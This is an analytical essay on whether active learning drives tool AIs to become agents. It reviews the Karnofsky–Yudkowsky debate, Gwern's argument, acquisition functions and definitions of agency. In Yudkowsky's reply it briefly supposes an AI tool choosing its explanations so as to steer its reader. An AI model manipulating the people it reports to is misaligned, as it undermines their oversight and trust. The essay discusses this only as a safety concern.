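# Active learning as the path by which tool AIs become agents

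## What are tool AIs, agents and active learning?

A tool AI computes and reports answers but leaves every action to people. An agent AI chooses actions to achieve an objective and carries them out itself. Navigation software that displays a route is a tool, while a car that drives itself along the route is an agent. The distinction matters in debates about AI safety because a system that cannot act seems to have fewer ways of doing harm, so some writers have hoped that very capable systems could remain tools.

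One argument against that hope is that tools would lose to agents in competition. Gwern Branwen made it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), partly on the grounds that a system that chooses its own data and experiments learns better than one that takes whatever data it is given. Machine learning researchers have long studied this kind of choosing, which they call active learning. The argument combines three separate claims: that choosing data helps a system learn, that a system that chooses its data is an agent, and that this benefit is why AI systems became agents. Someone could accept that choosing data helps a spam filter learn but deny that it makes the filter an agent.

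### Where the distinction came from

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn argued by phone and email over whether an AI far more intelligent than humans would have to act at all (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and people had asked it about the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, supported the institute, which worked on preventing a catastrophe from such an AI. Karnofsky said that if a program can calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, its designers can have it report the result and stop there. He gave Google Maps as an example, since it shows the user directions and a picture of the route but does not drive the car. If the route looks wrong, the user can change the request.

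When Tallinn pressed him, Karnofsky wrote the program in a few lines of pseudocode. It turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed store of data, selects the action whose outcome scores highest, and ends with the command "report". He added that the arguments for thinking such a program dangerous had never made sense to him, except perhaps for programs designed to rewrite their own source code or collect their own data. That is a large exception, because an active learner is a program that collects its own data.

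The fuller statement came on 11 May 2012, a date that Gwern's essay gives as May 2013. Karnofsky posted a long critique of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on the discussion forum LessWrong. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps, he wrote, scores several routes on such things as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. No single quantity drives its operation, so it has no reason to trick the user. He then boiled the difference down to a pair of two-step instruction sets:

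- **Tool:** (1) work out, from the existing data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P; (2) summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions score well.
- **Agent:** (1) work out, from the existing data set D, which action A would maximise P; (2) execute A.

A tool AI and an agent do the same calculation and differ only in what happens next. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the executing wherever they can separate it from the calculating, and he thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

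Neither instruction set contains a step in which D grows. Karnofsky had already addressed the objection that a system may need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is already a kind of acting. He answered that a tool takes D as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe, pre-approved ways to fetch more, such as calls to a Google service. If more data would help, the tool can print a proposal for what to collect and why, which people then review. He also allowed that people could later skip some of these reviews, one domain at a time, after seeing that the process worked as intended. This is a reasonable answer about safety, but every review takes somebody's time, and Karnofsky did not ask how much a tool would lose by waiting for it.

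Usage has shifted since then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt as it works through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. Interaction includes creating files, acting on the web and handing tasks to other agents. This definition drops the parameter to be maximised and adds adaptation. Karnofsky's agent calculates once and then executes, whereas an agent in the 2026 sense takes in the results of its earlier steps, so its data grow as it works.

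### Yudkowsky's reply and what it left open

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied later in 2012. He mainly objected that "just make suggestions" doesn't specify a design. A planner for hard problems cannot check every possible action the way Karnofsky's pseudocode did, so its proposals will depend on how it searches as well as on what the user wanted. Reporting those proposals is also hard. If a program recommended a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, no human reader could confirm that the protein folds as predicted, and a program that chose its explanations for their effect on the reader might end up steering the reader. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of software as an adviser, noting that cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs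 place orders within microseconds, because consulting a person would take too long or add too little.

That remark about cost comes close to an economic case against tools, but Yudkowsky used it only to explain why other researchers had not seen tool AI as the obvious solution. He left open whether a safe tool, if someone managed to build one, could compete with agents.

Others touched on the question without settling it. Tallinn had asked in 2011 about a world with several rival systems like Google Maps, and suggested that their owners would be under enormous pressure to improve the systems' predictions and reduce the time the systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed, but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner to switch one on would probably win outright. Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, remarked in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that an agent is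 "much more useful" for plans involving research and experiments, but did not develop the point. In the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), one reader pointed to self-driving cars and autopilots and predicted that tools would not stay tools for long.

Most of the dispute concerned speed and power. Only one passage bore directly on learning, an older one by Yudkowsky that Karnofsky quoted in order to reject. Yudkowsky had written that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, and that deciding how to think includes planning what knowledge to acquire. Karnofsky found this vague, and as written it was, because it left out what a system gains by planning what to learn. Machine learning researchers had been measuring that gain for years.

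### Passive and active learning

In passive learning, the learner does not choose its data. For example, a spam filter might learn from whichever messages its user flags as junk. These flags are labels, meaning correct answers attached to examples. The same filter becomes an active learner if it selects the few messages it is least sure how to classify and asks the user to label them.

Active learning rests on the hypothesis that a learner that can choose its data will perform better with less training (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*). Needing fewer labels hardly matters for spam, since users flag junk for free, but other labels take a lot of expert time. Marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, so one minute of speech can take a trained linguist nearly seven hours.

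Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) describe the basic loop in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter written for physicists:

1. Fit a model to a small set of labelled examples.
2. Score the unlabelled candidates with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful each label would be.
3. Obtain the label for the candidate with the highest score, or for a batch of high scorers.
4. Add the new labels to the training set, fit the model again, and return to step 2.

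One pass through the loop is a round. In the notation of *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026), with M for the current model, D_U for the unlabelled data and α for the acquisition function, the learner queries

x* = argmax α(x, M), taken over all x in D_U,

which means the candidate x with the highest score under the current model. When there are too many candidates to score, the learner draws a smaller pool from them and scores only that.

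A common choice for α is the model's uncertainty. If the spam filter gives a message probability p of being junk, α could be 1 − |2p − 1|, which peaks at p = 0.5. A message at p = 0.98 scores 0.04 and one at p = 0.55 scores 0.9, so the filter selects the second message for labelling. Settles gives an example with 400 points drawn from two neighbouring clouds, where the task is to tell which cloud a point came from. Thirty points picked at random mostly lie far from the border between the clouds and give little information about where it is. Picking thirty points by uncertainty instead puts them close to the border, which raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 in this deliberately simple case.

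The active learning loop differs from passive learning only in how the next example gets into the training set. After that, training usually proceeds as it would in passive learning. Selection is also typically myopic, meaning that the learner picks the query that looks best for the next step and doesn't plan further ahead.

Bayesian optimisation is closely related to active learning and uses the same kind of loop. The goal of active learning is to approximate a whole function, such as how an alloy's strength depends on its composition, while the goal of Bayesian optimisation is to find only the function's highest point, in this case the strongest alloy. Its acquisition function has to balance testing unfamiliar compositions against testing near the best one predicted so far.

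### From choosing examples to running experiments

In applied work, an active learner most often starts with a fixed pool of existing examples, such as emails or recordings, and selects which ones a person should label. In a variant, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner either requests a label for each one or skips it. In both cases, a query takes some of the annotator's time but otherwise doesn't change the world.

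A learner can also make up new examples to query, so it is not limited to the pool, but people cannot always label what it makes up. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had people label images that a neural network generated while learning to recognise handwritten characters. Many of the images were unrecognisable hybrids of several characters, so people could not label them sensibly.

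Sometimes the only way to answer a query is to run an experiment. Settles's example is the "robot scientist" that King and colleagues described in 2004, which investigated the metabolism of yeast. Each query was a yeast mutant and a mixture of chemicals to grow it in, and the label was whether the mutant thrived. To get the label, a laboratory robot had to mix the chemicals and grow the yeast.

Settles classifies the robot scientist's queries as composed because he sorts queries by where they come from. What has to happen before the answer arrives matters more for distinguishing tools from agents. A growth experiment uses up materials and changes something physical, and in another field that change could be dangerous or irreversible. Software that composed the same experiment but printed the recipe for a technician would still fit Karnofsky's definition of a tool.

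### Reinforcement learning and pretraining

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions. At each step the system observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a reward. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the largest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. As Duarte and colleagues explain, the system starts without an exact model of its environment and often has to learn how the environment responds by interacting with it or with a simulation, so the system's actions help determine the data it learns from.

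Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. It needs no human labels because the text already contains the right answers. Developers can then adapt the model to particular tasks. Standard pretraining is passive learning, because people, not the model, choose the text.

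## What did the 2016 argument claim?

Gwern wrote *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* at a time when researchers were finding new uses for reinforcement learning. In *2016 News*, his newsletter's review of that year, he singled out some surprising papers in which neural networks trained by reinforcement learning designed other neural networks. Earlier work had suggested that this was years away. He also noted that researchers increasingly used reinforcement learning to control a network's memory or other components. These systems acted only inside a computer, to make a program better at learning or predicting. Gwern concluded that if programs learn better when they make some of the decisions about their own learning, a system that makes none will fall behind even at answering questions, the job Karnofsky had in mind for tools.

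The "want" in Gwern's title is a figure of speech. The argument works even if a tool desires nothing, as long as its owners do better by giving it more choices. Gwern's argument is about what developers will build, whereas a similarly named post, *Tools want to become agents*, is about what a tool might recommend. In that post, a user asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal. The best plan makes the most effective use of the user's resources, which include the AI itself, so a very good plan would probably put the AI to work.

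Gwern has kept revising the essay. Its core, including the classification of actions and the proof that agents at least match tools, dates from 2016. He added remarks on the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 after OpenAI released them in 2020 and 2023, and a note on YouTube's recommendation system cites a talk from May 2019. He also added a link to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he summarizes as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

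### Customers want actions

Gwern also makes an argument that doesn't depend on learning, which is that people seldom want a prediction for its own sake. Someone searching a photo collection wants to find one picture and doesn't care how the software scores on a standard test of image recognition. An investor would rather have profits than good advice about which stock to buy, and a driver would rather arrive without driving. Having a person approve each step also slows the system down. Gwern therefore expects buyers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse at the job. He allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters or the worry that someone could hack a whole fleet of drones at once might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them would remain.

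This economic argument would be just as strong if agents learned no better than tools. Under this argument, a company or government that cared enough about safety could keep its tools, accept slower work, and still have systems as intelligent as anyone else's.

Gwern's other argument, which he considers more important, is that the best tool will at most equal the best agent in intelligence, and will be "probably worse, and possibly much worse". If he is right, anyone who stayed with tools would give up intelligence as well as convenience.

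### The learning argument in five steps

Gwern doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Data points differ greatly in how much a system can learn from them.
2. A system that chooses its own data points can therefore learn more from less data than a system that takes whatever comes.
3. The methods that teach a system to act well can also teach it to choose data well.
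4. Competition rewards the system that learns better.
5. So developers will keep handing such choices to their tools, and the tools will become agents.

Data points differ in value. Gwern's example is an image classifier that trains on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat. It will learn to answer "dog" every time, which is right for 99% of those photos but useless for finding cats. Fifty photos of each animal would teach it far more. Statisticians have long made use of such differences. If the organisers of a medical trial analyse results as they arrive, they can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. They can also assign more patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate, and Gwern cites gains of 50% or more over dividing patients evenly. He says even division is ideal when every treatment's results vary equally and every estimate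 matters equally, but that this is unusual.

The claim that a system learns more from less data when it chooses the data is less secure, because it holds only if the system can tell which data points are valuable before it sees their labels. On one simple problem that the essay cites, choosing reduces the number of labels needed to roughly the logarithm of the original number. Gwern also mentions a more favourable case, in which a teacher who knows where a straight border runs can convey it with two points. A learner choosing for itself has to find the border first, so this case only sets a limit on what choosing could achieve.

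The argument links active learning to agency through the premise that methods for acting can also choose data. They are able to do so. In one example, a reinforcement learning agent queries a search engine and picks the videos most useful for training a classifier. Gwern must have added this example after the first version, since the research appeared in 2017. But simpler methods often work too. The uncertainty score that selects messages for a spam filter is a fixed formula that nobody had to train to act. Competition could reward better selection of data without rewarding any general ability to act.

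Acting well can conflict with learning well. Suppose a clinic is comparing several treatments. It should give most of its trial patients whichever treatment looks best so far if it wants to cure as many of them as possible, but it has to keep testing the runner-up to find out which treatment really is best. Gwern writes that adaptive methods beat fixed ones at both goals, but the best adaptive method for one goal is generally not the best for the other.

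As for competition, Gwern admits that systems that make the extra choices are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. They also don't always save data, because they use some of it to learn how to make the choices. He still expects them to perform better eventually, by a margin that probably grows as hardware improves and datasets get larger. A developer with a small budget might still prefer a tool, and the idea that these systems learn more from less data is weaker.

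The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that a system which makes these choices counts as an agent. And it leaves open how much choice competition would push developers to give their tools. Gwern writes that agents "want more agency", yet one of his examples suggests that the gains from more choice can shrink quickly. If customers join one of n queues at random, the longest expected wait grows in proportion to log n / log log n. If each customer looks at d queues and joins the shortest, it grows only as log log n / log d. Almost all of the improvement comes from looking at two queues instead of one. The example concerns waiting, not learning, but if learning worked the same way, developers might give their tools only a little choice.

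### Five levels of action

By "action" Gwern means much more than moving a robot or sending an email. He sorts the choices that a neural network can make, or that another program can make on its behalf, into levels:

| Level | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | Which parts of an input to work on, and for how long | A network that computes longer on hard inputs than on easy ones |
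| Within training | Which examples to train on next, and how much to adjust after each batch | A program that raises or lowers the size of the adjustments as training goes on |
| Over data selection | Which new data points to obtain | An image classifier that requests labels for the photos it would learn most from |
| Over network design | How many layers to use and of what kind | A program that proposes network designs and learns from how well each one performs |
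| In the outside world | What to do in an environment that responds | A robot arm that tries a grip, registers whether it held and adjusts the next attempt |

Even the innermost level involves a trade-off between accuracy and computation. A network trained only to reduce its errors will compute for as long as possible on every input, so developers penalize it for each extra step. Gwern notes that the right penalty depends on the price of hardware and on how much people value the result. In a passage added after 2016, he quotes Jeff Dean of Google, who proposed using learned choices wherever engineers now rely on rules of thumb, such as in compilers and in scheduling computing jobs.

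Active learning is in the middle of the table, at data selection. Choosing which already labelled photos to study next belongs one level further in, within training, because it brings in no new information from outside. Gwern lists the design of experiments beside active learning, but he puts experiments that adapt to their own results at the outermost level, among actions in the outside world. The robot scientist with its yeast cultures would go there too. Gwern describes this level as covering environments that "aren't purely virtual", although the cases he develops there are programs that play Go and Atari games.

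A system could choose how long to compute, how to adjust its own training and how to design its own network, and still be a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because its dataset D never grows and it never executes anything. Much of the progress that impressed Gwern was of this kind. For example, he counts attention, which lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, as a form of action, and he credits it with large improvements in translation. But translation software only produces text for people to read. If attention is enough to make it an agent, then hardly any modern AI systems count as tools, and the prediction that agents will outcompete tools comes true by definition.

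Gwern replies that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers, and that an algorithm can do more as it models and controls more of them. He applies this to Karnofsky's example of Google Maps. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and routes that are best for each driver separately can slow everyone down. In a footnote he adds that Google presumably runs constant experiments on users to increase their use of the service, and suggests that Google Maps may be a "secret agent". This is a fair point about the company and its software taken together, but it is less relevant to whether the route-finding program would lose to a rival that drove the car.

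### Why choosing data should help

Gwern gives two explanations for why choosing the data should make so much difference. One is that most data points lie far from any decision boundary (the border between classes), and the system already gets them right, as in Settles's example of the two clouds. Adding any number of these points would hardly improve the system, while a single example from a region it has never encountered could improve it a great deal.

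The problem is worst when the data come from skilled people. Experts avoid the most serious mistakes, so records of their work seldom show what happens after one. Gwern gives the example of Go, where some strategies, such as repeatedly copying the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board, are so bad that they hardly appear in human games. A program that has only studied human games may therefore respond badly to them. Errors can also compound, because a poor move leads to an unfamiliar position, where the next move is more likely to be poor. Gwern cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that the total error can grow with the square of the time spent playing, so a game twice as long could produce four times as much error.

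A tool can still learn about these positions if its developers play the odd moves themselves and add the results to its dataset. Gwern writes "You need the right data, not more data", but people could supply the right data. His argument also requires the system to be better than its developers at finding the gaps in what it has learned. That seems right for a spam filter, which can score thousands of messages by its own uncertainty, a task no person would want to do. It is less obvious where a system is confidently wrong, because an uncertainty score won't flag those errors.

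The other explanation concerns tasks that require a long series of correct moves, where random data almost never contain a success. Gwern imagines a tool that has to learn to grip an object from a dataset of random robot arm movements. Suppose, for illustration, that a grip takes ten movements, the arm has four options for each, and only one sequence works. A random attempt then has a 1 in 4^10 chance of success, or about one in a million, so a dataset of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly contain no successful grips. A robot that could tell after each movement whether it had got closer would need at most forty trial movements, four for each step.

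That saving depends on the feedback as much as on the ability to act. If the robot finds out only at the end whether the grip held, it has no guidance until it succeeds by luck. Gwern acknowledges this with the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards. A program that explores it by making an occasional random move "might as well not be an agent", he writes, compared with one that seeks out unfamiliar situations. But even a crude agent can return to a success once it has found one, whereas a lucky sequence in a random dataset is as unlikely to occur a second time as it was the first.

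Few tools learn from random data, though, so this explanation has limited reach. Gwern says that a Go program would learn much less from randomly generated boards than from human games, which concentrate on the tiny fraction of moves that are any good. Yet a program that studies human games is still learning passively. People have already done the exploring, and their game records, like large collections of human writing, are full of successes. It may be harder for such a program to surpass the people it learned from. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, which became superhuman after it began playing against itself. His case against passive learning is therefore strongest where nobody has yet succeeded at the task, or where the aim is to do better than anyone has.

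### The superset proof

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose only to communicate. It therefore performs as well as a tool when other actions don't help, and better when they do.

In symbols, let T be the set of policies open to a tool and A the set open to an agent, and let V(π) be the value of following policy π. Every policy in T is also in A, so

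max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T.

The best tool policy is itself one of the agent's options, so the agent's best option cannot be worse.

The inequality means only that agents are at least as good as tools, so it would hold even if agents were never better at anything. If the best policy for a task is to report an answer and stop, the two sides are equal. Gwern notes that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent. His claim that tools will be worse, and possibly much worse, therefore has to rest on the evidence about learning.

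The proof also compares the best possible policies, whereas a real system has to learn its policy. Gwern adds two conditions. If actions don't help, the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting. If they do help, it needs a horizon long enough for the later gains to make up for what it lost while exploring.

Suppose an agent spends its first 20 days experimenting and does worse than a tool by 5 units of value each day, which leaves it 100 units behind. If its actions afterwards add 1 unit a day, it needs another 100 days to catch up, so a tool would be better for a three-month job. If actions turn out not to help at all, an agent that learns this perfectly will match the tool from then on but never recover the 100 units. An agent with too little data may keep acting and fall further behind.

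Neither proviso deals with the risk from wrong actions. If one mistake during those 20 days loses 10,000 units, the agent needs more than 27 years of daily gains to make up for it. Counting such damage in V doesn't fix this. The inequality remains true because the best agent policy avoids the mistake, but buyers have to choose among existing systems, which may fall well short of that policy. The option of doing nothing is also worth less to an agent's owner than the proof suggests, because the owner has to keep checking that the agent refrains when it should, whereas a tool's owner knows beforehand that it cannot act.

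### Predictions that can be checked

The essay gives no dates and few quantities, but it does commit Gwern to several claims that evidence could support or undermine:

1. With the same number of labels, a system that chooses which examples to learn from will be more accurate than one that learns from random examples.
2. The advantage of systems that make their own choices will probably grow as hardware improves, datasets get larger and tasks get harder.
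3. Systems that act and learn from the results will outperform any system that learns only from labelled examples.
4. Programs will make better choices than people do about the settings and designs of neural networks.
5. Where agents compete with tools, agents will displace them, and developers will turn their tools into agents.

The comparison between chosen and random examples is the easiest to test, since a researcher can run the same model both ways and count the labels each needs. The claim about learning from labelled examples is so broad that one clear exception would refute it as written, although Gwern could narrow it to hard problems. The claim that agents will displace tools is the hardest to refute, because Gwern allows that regulation or fear of disasters may hold agents back. A market that stayed with tools would prove him wrong only if those obstacles were absent.

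It is also the prediction people have been most willing to check against events. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* revisited the dispute eleven years after Karnofsky wrote that tools should be the "default picture" of how artificial general intelligence would work. One reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could for the economic value. Readers of the post *AGI isn't just a technology* disagreed about how much agency language models have. One saw surprisingly little, and another replied that they had an enormous amount and that it was increasing under competitive pressure "Exactly as predicted".

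Both verdicts in Gwern's favour are based not on learning but on usefulness and competition, which his economic argument would explain without active learning. *AGI isn't just a technology* adds another possible cause that Gwern left out. A system that sets its own sub-goals can work backwards from an objective and break a hard problem into parts. Any of these pressures could turn tools into agents, so evidence for the learning argument in particular would have to show developers giving systems control over their data because the systems learned better that way, or agents outperforming tools because of data that their own actions produced.

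## When does choosing data make a system an agent?

Under some definitions, a system becomes an agent as soon as it chooses any data. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The broadest comes from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who count anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition is closer to active learning, because it requires an agent to act "so as to affect what it senses in the future". A spam filter does this when it picks messages for its user to label.

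If definitions like these settled the matter, Gwern's conclusion would follow immediately, but it would matter little to the dispute over tools, which is about safety. A spam filter gains no new ways of doing harm by requesting labels. The argument works only if data selection leads to a stronger kind of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a way to describe stronger agency. They treat agency as a matter of degree and grade systems by their autonomy, their power to affect their environment, the complexity of their goals and the generality of what they can do.

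### Features that come in degrees

Systems that choose their data vary in at least five ways that affect how much like an agent they are:

- Range of actions: a system may choose only from a list of emails, or it may be able to do nearly anything that money and software allow.
- Planning: it may consider only the next query, or also the later queries that each possible answer would lead to.
- Adaptation: it may follow a schedule that someone fixed beforehand, or change course as results arrive.
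- Persistence: its aim may end with the task or carry over to the next one.
- Effects: its queries may leave the world as it was, or change it.

A system can have a lot of one feature and little of another. For example, a chess program plans many moves ahead but can only move pieces.

Adaptation is the hardest of these to judge. One reader of *Tools want to become agents* denied that the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that adjusts to walls and furniture, was an agent, and another called it a textbook case. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter test, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat fails this test because it would go on switching the heater on whenever the room got cold, even if the heater started to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if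 they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together pass.

A spam filter that selects messages by uncertainty fails for the same reason. If its user starts labelling the ambiguous messages at random, those labels are worthless. The filter keeps selecting ambiguous messages anyway, because each label changes its model but not its rule for choosing messages.

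Most reinforcement learning systems also fail this test once their training is over, according to Kenton and colleagues, because the policy no longer changes. Many programs that choose experiments would fail for the same reason. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) describes one approach in which developers train the policy on simulated experiments and then use it on real ones. The test correctly traces the policy's aims back to its training, but it seems too lenient as a guide to safety, because a policy that has stopped learning can still do damage if it controls a laboratory.

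### Looking one step ahead or many

A myopic learner chooses

x* = argmax α(x | D).

This is the rule from the basic active learning loop, in which the acquisition function α scores each possible query x. Here it is written with D, the data collected so far, in place of the fitted model. *Differentiating Policies for Non-Myopic Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes this rule as looking only one step ahead.

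A planner also counts what each query would make possible later. Jiang, Karrer and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees*, start with a function u(D) for the usefulness of a dataset. In their work this is the best result found so far, for example the strength of the strongest alloy tested. The value of a single query is the improvement it should bring:

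v₁(x | D) = E[u(D ∪ {(x, y)}) − u(D)],

where y is the unknown result of query x, D ∪ {(x, y)} is the dataset after adding that result, and E is the average over possible results, weighted by how likely the model considers them. With k queries left, the value becomes

vₖ(x | D) = v₁(x | D) + E[max vₖ₋₁(x′ | D ∪ {(x, y)})],

where x′ is the next query and the maximum runs over all the options for it. Choosing the x with the highest vₖ at each step, with k falling by one each time, gives the policy π that maximises the expected value of u(Dₖ), where Dₖ is the dataset after all k queries. A policy here is a rule that turns any dataset into a next query.

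The myopic learner and the planner both pick the option with the highest score. They differ in how they calculate the score, so someone watching the queries might not be able to tell which system had planned ahead.

Planning can make a diagnosis more accurate. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient has a disease, and the chance is 50%. One of two tests is perfectly accurate and the other is no better than a coin toss, but which is which depends on the patient's blood type, and the two blood types are equally common. Checking the blood type alone doesn't improve the diagnosis, while running either test raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 50% to 75%. A myopic rule therefore starts with a test, and whichever measurement it takes second, its average chance of being correct stays at 75%. A planner that can take two measurements checks the blood type, runs the accurate test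 and is always right. With three measurements, the myopic rule does equally well, because it can check the blood type and run both tests.

*BRiG-AFA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programs that choose which facts to collect about a case before classifying it. On an artificial problem, planning raised accuracy from 64.1% to 69.0% when the program could collect two facts, but by less than one percentage point when it could collect eight. The gain was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, where each fact was the value of one pixel. With four pixels, the planning version scored 49.8% and the myopic version 39.6%. Averaged over five budgets from two to sixteen pixels, the myopic version barely beat choosing pixels at random.

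Planning further ahead brings smaller and smaller gains. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on nine artificial functions that earlier researchers had picked because they were hard. The score is the share of the distance between the best starting value and the true maximum that the search managed to cover:

| Steps considered | Average score | Seconds per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 1.2 |
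| 2 | 0.725 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.747 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 0.753 | 197.7 |

Most of the improvement came from considering a second step. On one of the nine functions, one-step choice beat all three planners. Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the gains levelled off because longer plans are harder to optimise or because they rely more on a model that may be wrong. For an experiment that takes a week, the computing time would matter little, but errors in the model would still be a problem.

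Planning several measurements ahead does not always help. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) explains that looking only one step ahead each time can be optimal, or close to it, when each measurement contributes more or less independently. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) finds, in calculations based on its own model of how training runs improve, that looking well beyond two steps helps when each further measurement uses few resources. According to the tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), one-step formulas remain the ones in wide use because even two-step planning is often too hard to compute.

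Planning can help a system choose data even when its range of actions is narrow. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Single-Pixel Imaging using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to choose the patterns through which a camera with a single light sensor measures a scene. Training rewards each choice for the information gained over the rest of the sequence, so the policy learns to plan, but its only action is to choose the next pattern.

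### Five systems that choose their data

The table grades five systems by these features, from a textbook algorithm to a system with a budget.

| System | Range of actions | Planning | Adapts to results? | Does its aim persist across tasks? | Do its queries change the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Pick a position in a sorted list | One step | Yes, by a fixed rule | No | No |
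| Classifier with a fixed pool | Pick an example for a person to label | Usually one step | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Program that picks the next chemical mixture | Any mixture within set limits | Usually one step | Yes | No | Yes, inside the laboratory |
| Planner for a year of experiments | Any experiment the laboratory can run | Many steps | Yes | For the year | Yes, and some effects may last |
| Language-model system that can buy materials and write code | Nearly anything that money and software allow | Few steps or many | Yes, and it can change its methods | Only if developers give it lasting goals | Yes, potentially anywhere |

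How much a system gains by choosing its data is a poor guide to how much of an agent it is. Binary search, for example, finds a name in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. It needs at most 20 checks for a list of a million names, while reading from the beginning takes about 500,000 on average. Few active learners gain as much from choosing their data, yet hardly anyone would call binary search an agent.

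The classifier is similar. Its formula is more complicated and a person supplies its answers, but it can still only select items from a list. The chemistry program's queries have physical effects, so a bad choice could start a fire. As with the robot scientist, whether the program is a tool in Karnofsky's sense depends on whether it carries out its own experiments.

A planner for a year of experiments has to weigh early results against later opportunities, and it may also decide when to stop. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) treats both as one problem, in which the best rule is to stop once the reward for stopping is at least the expected value of continuing. This planner has an aim that lasts for months, but people could still review its proposals one at a time, in which case it would resemble a very good research adviser.

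The biggest change comes with the language-model system. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), which concerns automated research in cosmology, writes the choice of each action as

aₜ ~ π(· | G, T, Cₜ₋₁).

The action aₜ at step t comes from a policy π, which depends on a high-level goal G, the available tools T and the context Cₜ₋₁ (the information the system has before that step). Collecting data is just one kind of action in this formula, which has no list of queries. Adding a payment tool would let the system make purchases without changing the formula.

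Developers can give a system extra actions for learning and remove them afterwards. The language-model system in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) learns the rules of business software by changing records and looking for other changes that follow. If it edits the quantity on an order and the total changes too, a rule probably links them. After this stage, it can no longer run experiments and works as a tool, answering questions from the rules it has worked out.

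### Google Maps as a "secret agent"

Gwern draws the boundary between tool and agent elsewhere, suggesting in a footnote to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that Google Maps may be a "secret agent". He argues that the service has everything a reinforcement learning agent needs. Its environment is the road system, which it can observe only in part. Its reward is usage and advertising revenue, and its actions include the variations Google tests on users. Drivers' phones send back the results, and usage rises or falls in response. Gwern concludes that Google's engineers may have designed a tool, but its commercial setting has turned it into an agent with a hidden reward function.

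Whether this is right depends partly on which system we mean. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires first deciding where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Without some limit on what counts as a goal, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has that as its goal. The route-finding program looks like a tool on its own, but much more like an agent when the system also includes Google's staff, experiments and users.

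The test from Kenton and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If drivers began to abandon the app because they disliked its routes, the program would keep ranking routes by travel time until Google's staff noticed and changed it. The company, rather than the program, adapts and has the lasting aim, as it would if it published paper maps. Gwern has shown that a tool can be part of an agent, but not that the tool has become one.

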